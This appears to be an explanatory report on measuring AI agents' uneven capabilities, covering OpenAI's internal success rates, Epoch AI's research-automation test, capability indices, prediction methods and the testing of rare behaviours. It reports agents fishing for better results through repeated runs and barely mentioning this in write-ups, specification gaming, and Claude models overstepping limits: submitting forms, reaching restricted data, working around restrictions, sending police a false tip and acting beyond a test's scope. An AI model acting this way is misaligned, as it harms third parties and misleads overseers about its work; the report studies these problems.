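METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that gave participants eight hours to make the same training program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Because everyone had AI and worked on the same task, participants couldn't skew the results by holding back tasks they disliked doing by hand. The result suggests how quickly a user's experience with one model can go out of date when a new one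 is released, though the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of AI over no AI.

People can underestimate or overestimate a new model. Someone who learned in 2023 not to trust GPT-4 with a spreadsheet may still be doing by hand what a current model does well. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the opposite mistake of seeing a new model's strong test results and assuming it has improved just as much at untested tasks. It argues that people can't fully get rid of such misperceptions.

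Even the highest overall scores don't show what a model can do in a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index, which combines models' results on many tests, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

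## Uneven success on research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI checked how its agents had done on tasks its research staff had already given them, to learn which tasks the agents could do, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

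| Task | Period in 2026 | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

A training run is the process in which a model learns, and someone has to watch it for crashes and other problems. Serving code runs the finished model for users, for example by grouping their requests into batches.

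A single success rate for "AI research" would hide the gap between these two jobs. If researchers made equal numbers of both kinds of request, the average would be 52%, far below the rate for monitoring and far above the rate for serving code. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the requests, the average would rise to 65.5% even if no agent had improved.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The title is a little misleading, because a manager would expect an intern who is good at one of these tasks to be passable at the others.

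### How OpenAI judged success

The tasks were requests that staff made during their work. OpenAI described its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the September report. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI updated the method for the comparison between March and October, so the September figures may not match the later ones exactly.

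In September, OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier finds a clear outcome for 60 of 100 tasks, and 28 of those are successes. The reported success rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28%, if the agent failed all 40 unclear tasks, to 68%, if it succeeded at all of them.

The table counts only tasks that agents completed without help. According to the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was also true in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, they would have completed more than 26% in total, including those where people helped.

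"Researcher" is a broad term here too. OpenAI uses it for everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### The tasks researchers chose to hand over

The researchers chose which tasks to give agents, and they presumably favoured those they expected to go well. The 46% success rate is therefore probably higher than it would be across all two-to-four-hour research tasks. High-level planning, for instance, made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, so the figures are weak evidence of how well agents would do it.

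By contrast, the success rate falls when researchers give agents tasks they will probably fail, which can be worthwhile if delegating takes little time. If a task takes three hours by hand, and writing the request and checking the result takes 20 minutes, delegating it saves time on average whenever the agent has more than an 11% chance of success. A researcher running several agents at once can try many tasks with low odds. The calculation assumes that checking reliably catches failures.

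This may be why researchers value agents that fail more than half the time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people on how many colleagues they would give up to have the most advanced agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team. These answers may be unreliable, since the programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speedup.

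Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also distort the trend. Suppose there are two kinds of three-hour task, and agents' success rate stays at 60% on the easier kind and 15% on the harder kind. If the easier kind grows from 18% to 69% of requests, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

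A shift that large seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, since models improved on many fixed tests over the same months. Users may also have moved to harder requests, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for a move to harder requests, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

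Anthropic's comparable figure measures the share of work that Claude leads, not its success rate. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the task after a general instruction, with a person supervising. The 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time, and it relies partly on ratings by Claude. An agent could succeed at every task it received and still lead very little of the work if people rarely gave it tasks.

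### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI instead gave agents an entire research project. An agent had to invent a way of training a language model that would beat a strong existing method (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*; summary in Owen and Bye, 2026). It had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for 125 days.

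The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieved:

(agent's result − existing method's result) / (SDPO's result − existing method's result)

For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would get 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15%, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol would have scored 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The 15% comes from comparing results after similar amounts of time. Sol also seems to have copied its method from earlier work.

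Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good ones. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). If results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than it is when only the best of ten runs is kept. In their write-ups, Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them, so a person had to check everything.

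Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but none matched its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Claude Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as having one.

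The test covers a single invention and sets a high standard. SDPO is a published success, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have come up with anything as good.

### Two views of the same occupation

OpenAI's 46% is a share of tasks, while Epoch AI's 15% is a share of the improvement on one task, so the two numbers can't be compared. The two evaluations also cover different parts of a researcher's job. OpenAI's figures show that agents can do many pieces of real research work when people choose the pieces and put them together, but not whether an agent could manage a project alone. In Epoch AI's test, two agents failed to do one such project. The test didn't measure how useful they would be to a researcher who still made the difficult decisions.

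The results are consistent with agents being weakest at making decisions. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton project in which researchers graded agents' attempts at questions from the researchers' own work. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers rejected their papers.

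Claude Fable 5 did very well on a more narrowly defined research task. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on minimising the time a single GPU needs to train a network to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy. It reports that Fable reached the state of the art and was also very good at exploiting loopholes in the task.

### Why the results are so uneven

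Task length has the clearest statistical support among the proposed causes. OpenAI's agents did worse on the longer tasks in both months, by about as much as METR's time-horizon curve would predict. With the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5, the curve predicts that doubling a task's length cuts a 46% success rate to 33% and a 23% rate to 15%, while OpenAI measured 35% and 13%.

But task length is a poor explanation for the gap between monitoring and serving code. On the same curve, success would fall from 79% to 25% only if the serving tasks took people about 20 times as long as the monitoring tasks.

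An experiment on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing, supports the idea that missing context can cause agents to fail. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. *Evaluations and Measurement* reports that when testers kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead of cutting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI attributes the improvement to these two settings, which means the scaffold caused much of the model's apparent weakness.

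That experiment concerned the agent's memory of its own work. An agent may also lack knowledge that employees carry in their heads, which is harder to test. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or contractor could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) required agents to gather context as employees do, and the two leading models averaged 65%. This result is consistent with missing context holding agents back, but other difficulties of real work could also explain it.

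Karpathy emphasises one cause, automatic training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Such training does improve models at those tasks, but it is much less clear whether it explains the pattern here. A computer can check whether serving code works and how fast it runs, yet the agents did badly on that task. Epoch AI's task also had a numerical score. The speed contest may have suited Fable better because each attempt takes so little time that an agent can try many ideas. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they received automatic rewards for a kind of task.

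The evidence on training data is also indirect. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not, but Astra is also a stronger model. Agents struggle with OpenAI's private serving code, perhaps because of gaps in their training data, but they monitor OpenAI's training runs well, and those are private too.

AI models' weak perception is well documented. The models tested in Humanity's First Exam had the most trouble with pictures, where people did best. This weakness probably matters little for OpenAI's results, because agents can write code and monitor training runs mostly in text. It better explains failures in jobs such as graphic design.

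### How quickly a profile goes out of date

New models came out after Epoch AI built its test but before it finished the write-up. Other results have become outdated just as quickly. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game, and concluded that AI struggles to learn from experience. Claude Fable 5.2 came out four months later. It and two Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially over ten games, and Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes the gain as close to that of people.

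Agents' success rates can rise quickly and still be low. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a set of online freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. By July the October figure was badly out of date, but agents still failed at most of the projects. Scores in the July update also varied widely between models, with GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%.

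The division of labour between people and agents is also changing. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks but rose more steeply on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Doubling the March figure for the longer tasks would have given 26%, but the agents completed 35%. Scaling all the numbers in an old profile equally therefore won't bring it up to date.

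## Measuring an uneven capability profile and predicting results on new tasks

If an agent's strengths and weaknesses follow a pattern, a tester could measure the pattern and use it to predict how the agent will do at tasks it has never attempted. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a measure called the jaggedness index. They choose a set of abilities, compare a model's score on each with people's scores, and calculate how widely the results spread.

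### The jaggedness index

The method first expresses each of the model's scores as a number of human standard deviations above or below the human average:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the human standard deviation. If people average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 70 has a *z* of 2.

A model may be so far ahead of people at one task that this task would dominate the result. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the values at a limit, such as 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

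*J* = √[(1 / *N*) × Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

where *N* is the number of abilities and *z̄* is the average of the clipped values. The index is zero for any model that is equally far above or below people at everything, so a very weak model can have a perfect score.

Their example uses two tests, the AIME mathematics competition of 2025 and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
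|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two abilities, the index is half the gap between them. The gap fell from 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, which improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

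Gemini 2.5 Pro's *z* could rise by at most 0.51 in mathematics but by up to 2.59 on the puzzles, so nearly any large improvement would have lowered its jaggedness index. A perfect score gives a *z* of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so even a model that made no mistakes on either would have an index of 0.47.

On tests without such a ceiling, clipping can instead hide large differences between a model's abilities. Once a model is at least three standard deviations ahead of people in every ability, all its values become 3 and its index becomes zero. It would then count as perfectly smooth even if it were four standard deviations ahead in one ability and 40 in another.

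### What the index depends on

The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. In the example, the human results in mathematics come from a group that Morris and colleagues describe as experts, while the results for the puzzles come from the general population. Suppose ordinary adults would solve an average of one of the 15 mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be 12.2 standard deviations ahead, clipped to 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01.

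The choice of tasks can change the index even more. If a tester used nine mathematics tests and one set of puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same *z* of 1.99 on all nine mathematics tests, its index would fall to 0.90. The model would be unchanged, but its index would be about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

It is also hard to say how large an index must be to count as unusual. People as a group have an index of zero by definition, but individuals are uneven too, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, which is why they compare models with group averages. If two abilities were unrelated and normally distributed, about one person in five would have an index of at least 0.91, and one in 30 would have an index of at least 1.50. Fewer people would reach these values if those who are good at one ability tend to be good at the other. Publishing how the index varies among individuals would make a model's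 result easier to interpret.

They present the two tests only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research. A full version could cover mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the tasks people give to AI. The list of *z* values, which they call the jaggedness profile, would be more useful than the index to anyone choosing a model, because someone who needs help with mathematics could look up the value for mathematics, 1.99.

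A falling index does not necessarily mean a safer model. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged model may be too weak in some areas to carry out a complex harmful plan alone. But it may also be superhuman in a narrow field and lack the common sense to work there safely.

### What test scores have in common

An uneven profile can still be predictable. Epoch AI compared how pairs of tests rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. So a model that does well at mathematics will probably also do well at coding.

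The Epoch Capabilities Index makes use of this agreement by combining 41 tests into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The formula for a model's expected score on a test is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

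A program finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores. The original data contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

A single capability number per model reproduces the scores well. The formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average on tests with more than 40 scores, and 71% on tests with more than 25. Capability also accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

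Prediction is harder than these figures suggest. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to the same test scores, and matching those scores is easier than predicting new ones. The models also span several years of rapid progress. Almost any test will rank GPT-2, from 2019, below a model from 2025, and Epoch AI warns that comparing models so far apart raises the correlations. Someone choosing between two current models cares about much smaller differences, and tests may not rank those models in the same order.

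Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests how much a general score leaves out. Using only tests created since 2023, it found the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variance between models. This combination gave every test a positive weight, as a measure of general capability should, and accounted for about half of the variance.

The other half contained one more pattern, which was only borderline significant. It separated models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. A colleague who saw the list of tests said "it's Claude", and the five models that fitted the pattern best were all Claude models. Everything else looked like random noise, so the unexplained half doesn't consist entirely of stable strengths and weaknesses that a better formula could capture.

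Epoch AI has since measured such differences directly. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index that use only the tests from one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models scored above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

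The general factor is consistent with the evidence that models are jagged, because the index compares models only with one another. If all models miscount half-hidden keys, the formula will assign the counting test a high difficulty, even though people would find it easy, and no model will stand out. Models can be very uneven by human standards and still have similar profiles, which makes a new model's results easier to predict from those of older ones.

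It is less clear whether this will hold for new kinds of task. Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything they do, or many separate abilities that all improve because developers work on whatever their customers want. Under the second explanation, a more capable model might be no better at a task that no developer had worked on. Existing test scores look much the same under both explanations. Epoch AI takes Claude's weaker mathematics as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and the benefits apparently did not fully carry over.

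### Rating what a question demands

Users often want to know whether a model will get a particular question right, but its average score gives every question the same chance of success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what each question demands, then use those ratings to predict whether a model will answer it correctly.

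They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Most cover kinds of reasoning or knowledge, such as logic, understanding other people's minds, or the natural sciences. Two others rate how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. For example, a puzzle might describe how five groups overlap, two at a time, and ask what follows about the first and the last. It might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds. A separate scale measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

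GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the scales.

Fifteen language models then answered all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, calculated from questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3 because its chance of success at each level would be the same.

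The simplest way to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly is to compare its abilities with the question's demands. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program on each model's earlier results so that it could learn how different demands combine.

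They measured discrimination, which is how well a method separates the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The table compares their method with two that predict directly from the text of the question, one by training a language model and the other by using a numerical summary of the words. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What was new | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Summary of the words |
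|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole tests | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predicting the same chance for every question would score 0.5. The predicted percentages were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about one percentage point for familiar tasks and four for new tests.

This is strong evidence that a model's failures follow a pattern. Nineteen ratings per question and a record of the model's past answers predict quite well where it will fail, whereas a user who judges it by one impressive answer can easily be misled. This method's advantage over the others was largest on new tests, where predictions are most useful.

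The method is less accurate than some descriptions suggest. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's discrimination score for questions from familiar tasks. That score differs from the share of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be correct 71% of the time but have a discrimination score of only 0.5.

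Predictions for new tests were also worse for reasoning models. Discrimination fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the set had few questions hard enough for o1, which often succeeded even at level 5. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding harder questions and extending the scales, and this would matter much more for current models than for o1. The questions were also text-only, so the scales don't cover the pictures that caused most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam.

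### Predicting coding agents' results

An agent's success also depends on its scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate separate abilities for the model and the scaffold and add them together:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ₘ + *θ*ₛ − *β*)))

where *θ*ₘ is the model's ability, *θ*ₛ is the scaffold's ability and *β* is the difficulty of the task. For a task that no agent has attempted, they estimate the difficulty from its description, the project's code, the official solution and the tests that check the repair.

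The data are public results from four coding tests, including SWE-bench Verified. The next table gives the range of discrimination scores. The simple predictions use either the agent's or the task's average success rate. The upper limit is the formula's score when the results it predicts were also used to fit it.

| What was new | Simple prediction | Ge and colleagues | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
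| Tasks from a familiar test | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Combination of a familiar model and scaffold | 0.84–0.85 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Whole test | 0.57–0.64 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.91 |

The middle row looks best largely because other agents had already attempted all the tasks. Predicting from only the number of those agents that solved each task gives a score of about 0.85.

Most users are closer to the top or bottom row, and they also lack the official solution, since they want the agent to find it. Ge and colleagues had a language model judge new tasks, and its discrimination was between 0.71 and 0.79 from the description alone and between 0.75 and 0.85 when it also had the code, solution and tests. These predictions are useful for deciding which tasks to try first, but too uncertain for handing over a task without checking the result.

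*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) measured how well a similar formula predicts an agent's overall score, using data from 166 agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified and 143 submitted to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| What the earlier data included | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the scaffold | 7.4 | 4.1 |
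| Only one of them | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 11.7 | 19.6 |

The SWE-bench figure in the top row covers only pairs of models and scaffolds that had not appeared together before. Averaging the same model's other scores gave errors of 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench, so the formula added little. With a new scaffold or model, the typical error was about 11 points, several times the two- or three-point gains that developers often announce.

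### When a scaffold suits one model and not another

Adding a model's ability to its scaffold's works only if a good scaffold helps all models about equally. Ge and colleagues conclude that it does. Bulut tested this and found that the pairing of model and scaffold also matters, though usually not much. Among the SWE-bench agents whose models and scaffolds both appeared in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the differences in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. These shares are rough because there were only 35 such agents, and the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%.

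An effect that is small on average can be large in particular cases. In a scaffold made by the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53% of the tasks, its best result among the scaffolds compared. GPT-4o solved 26% in the same scaffold, but 38% to 39% in two others.

Bjarnason and colleagues' software-repair experiment contains an even clearer exception. At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview scored three points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. The formula would predict a similar gain for Devstral-2, but that model scored almost 29 points lower in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview's training in R2E-Gym may explain part of the difference. Ge and colleagues warn that adding the abilities may stop working as developers train more models together with particular scaffolds.

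The formula also assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard. It gives each agent one level of ability, so it predicts that a better agent has a better chance at every task. In Bulut's analysis, the formula ranked the tasks in the same order for every agent. If an agent solves many hard tasks but fails at one easy kind, the formula will overestimate its chances on those easy tasks.

### How much testing a prediction can replace

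All these methods predict from earlier test results. Zhou and colleagues need a record of a model's answers to predict its next answer. Ge and colleagues leave out agents whose model or scaffold is missing from their data. When an agent's model and scaffold are both missing, Bulut's formula can only predict the average.

Predictions can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent needs to be tested on. Most tasks are so easy or so hard for a given agent that the result is nearly certain and adds little information. An adaptive test picks the task on which the agent's estimated chance of success is closest to 50%, then updates the estimate after each result and picks again.

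In Bulut's data, estimates of the success rate on all 500 tasks were off by 3.2 points on average when based on 25 tasks chosen this way. The share solved in 25 random tasks was off by 7.0 points. According to Ge and colleagues, running an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. At the same average cost per task, 25 tasks would cost about $18 to $25. Running 25 chosen tasks is a good way to place a new agent roughly among existing ones, but not to detect a gain of two points.

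Ge and colleagues also found that they could estimate an untested agent's performance from its model and scaffold about as accurately as from its results on ten random tasks. Once the agent had attempted about 40 tasks, starting with that estimate made almost no difference to accuracy.

The savings depend on knowing how hard the tasks are, and testers learn this from many other agents' results. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds has no such results for its own customers' requests. It could estimate how hard the requests are from their descriptions, but it would have to run the agent on some of them to check the estimates.

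Predictions also give little information about how much results vary between runs of the same task. A predicted 60% chance of success could describe agent A from the first section, which may succeed or fail at any task. It could also describe agent B, which always solves the same 60% of tasks, if the predictor can't distinguish those tasks from the others.

Data with one result per task, such as the public results for SWE-bench Verified, cannot distinguish the two. Terminal-Bench usually records five attempts, but Ge and colleagues' main analysis counts a task as solved if at least half of the attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds three times out of five then gets the same result as one that succeeds every time.

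Even predicting the same agent's next score was harder than expected. When Bulut's data already included a submission with the same model and scaffold, the prediction was off by 4.6 points on average. The formula also gave a range for the agent's ability that should have been right 95% of the time but was right only 58%. Chance can explain only part of the 4.6-point error. With the 1.5-point standard deviation typical of Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, two scores from an unchanged agent would differ by 1.7 points on average.

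Bulut suggests that some submissions with the same labels used different versions of the scaffold or allowed a different number of attempts. Mistakes in the records can distort the results even more. A file for Gemini 3 Pro marked every task as failed, although the agent's reported score was 69.6%. Including that file and one other faulty file would have made the estimated effect of the pairing more than five times as large.

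## Rare actions that success rates do not reveal

Even an accurate prediction that an agent will complete a task does not cover what else it may do along the way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers. For example, they submitted forms they should not have and reached restricted data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

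In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a page about the murder that had a form for tips from the public. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

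Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

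A success rate would probably not have revealed the problem. The agent invented a task and performed it, as required, so a tester counting completed tasks might well have recorded a success. Scoring by results can even favour unwanted actions. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The run passes if the workaround produces the right answer, but fails if the agent stops and reports the obstacle.

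The cases described in detail came from ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's (2026) Korean summary of the report. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

### What 300 clean runs rule out

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of never seeing it in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no harmful action in 300 runs can therefore conclude only that the rate is below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million runs with no harmful action.

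The next table shows how often a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 10,000 would turn up.

| Runs | Chance of seeing it at least once | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 100 |

If an agent causes an incident about once in 10,000 runs, a company could test it 1,000 times, probably see no incidents, and then have about 100 in the first million uses. Even Bjarnason and colleagues' software-repair experiment, with its 60,000 runs, had only 5,000 for each configuration, which would give a 39% chance of seeing such a rare behaviour at least once in a given configuration. Comparing two agents' average scores takes far fewer runs, because every run adds information about the average, whereas nearly all runs look the same when a behaviour is rare.

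*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of its completions (single responses) and was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%, or two in a million.

A rate per response can make a behaviour look rarer than users find it, because an agent produces many responses in one run. If a behaviour had an independent 0.01% chance of appearing in each response, it would appear in about one in 320 runs of 31 responses.

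### Why varied use makes rare behaviour harder to find

These calculations assume that the test runs are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use. This matters because a behaviour can be very rare overall but common in a particular situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit the use of such models for hacking. The model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and these actions affected real people and organisations.

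Suppose one situation in 1,000 triggers a harmful action 20% of the time, and the others never do. The overall rate is then one in 5,000. A tester who runs the agent once in each of 300 random situations has a 5.8% chance of seeing the action. A tester who runs it 30 times in each of ten random situations has only a 1.0% chance, because the ten will almost certainly not include one that triggers the action. If the second tester sees no harmful action in those 300 runs, they still can't conclude that the rate is below 1%, because they have tested only ten situations.

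Testers therefore need variety, as they do when they estimate an average score. But nobody has a complete list of the situations an agent will meet, and those situations change as people find new uses for it. Random web pages are one way to get variety. In Philadelphia they exposed a behaviour that the instructions had failed to prevent, but they also led to a real police department receiving the false tip. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This prevents similar accidents, but simulated websites may leave out the unusual pages on which an agent does something unexpected.

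### Searching millions of transcripts

Companies can also search the records of past runs for rare actions. Anthropic did this after learning that Claude models might have reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them.

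Six in 141,006 runs is about 0.004%, but BTW Media warns against treating that as a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, task and configuration. Many of the runs may never have given the model a chance to reach a real system, and the rate among those that did could be far higher.

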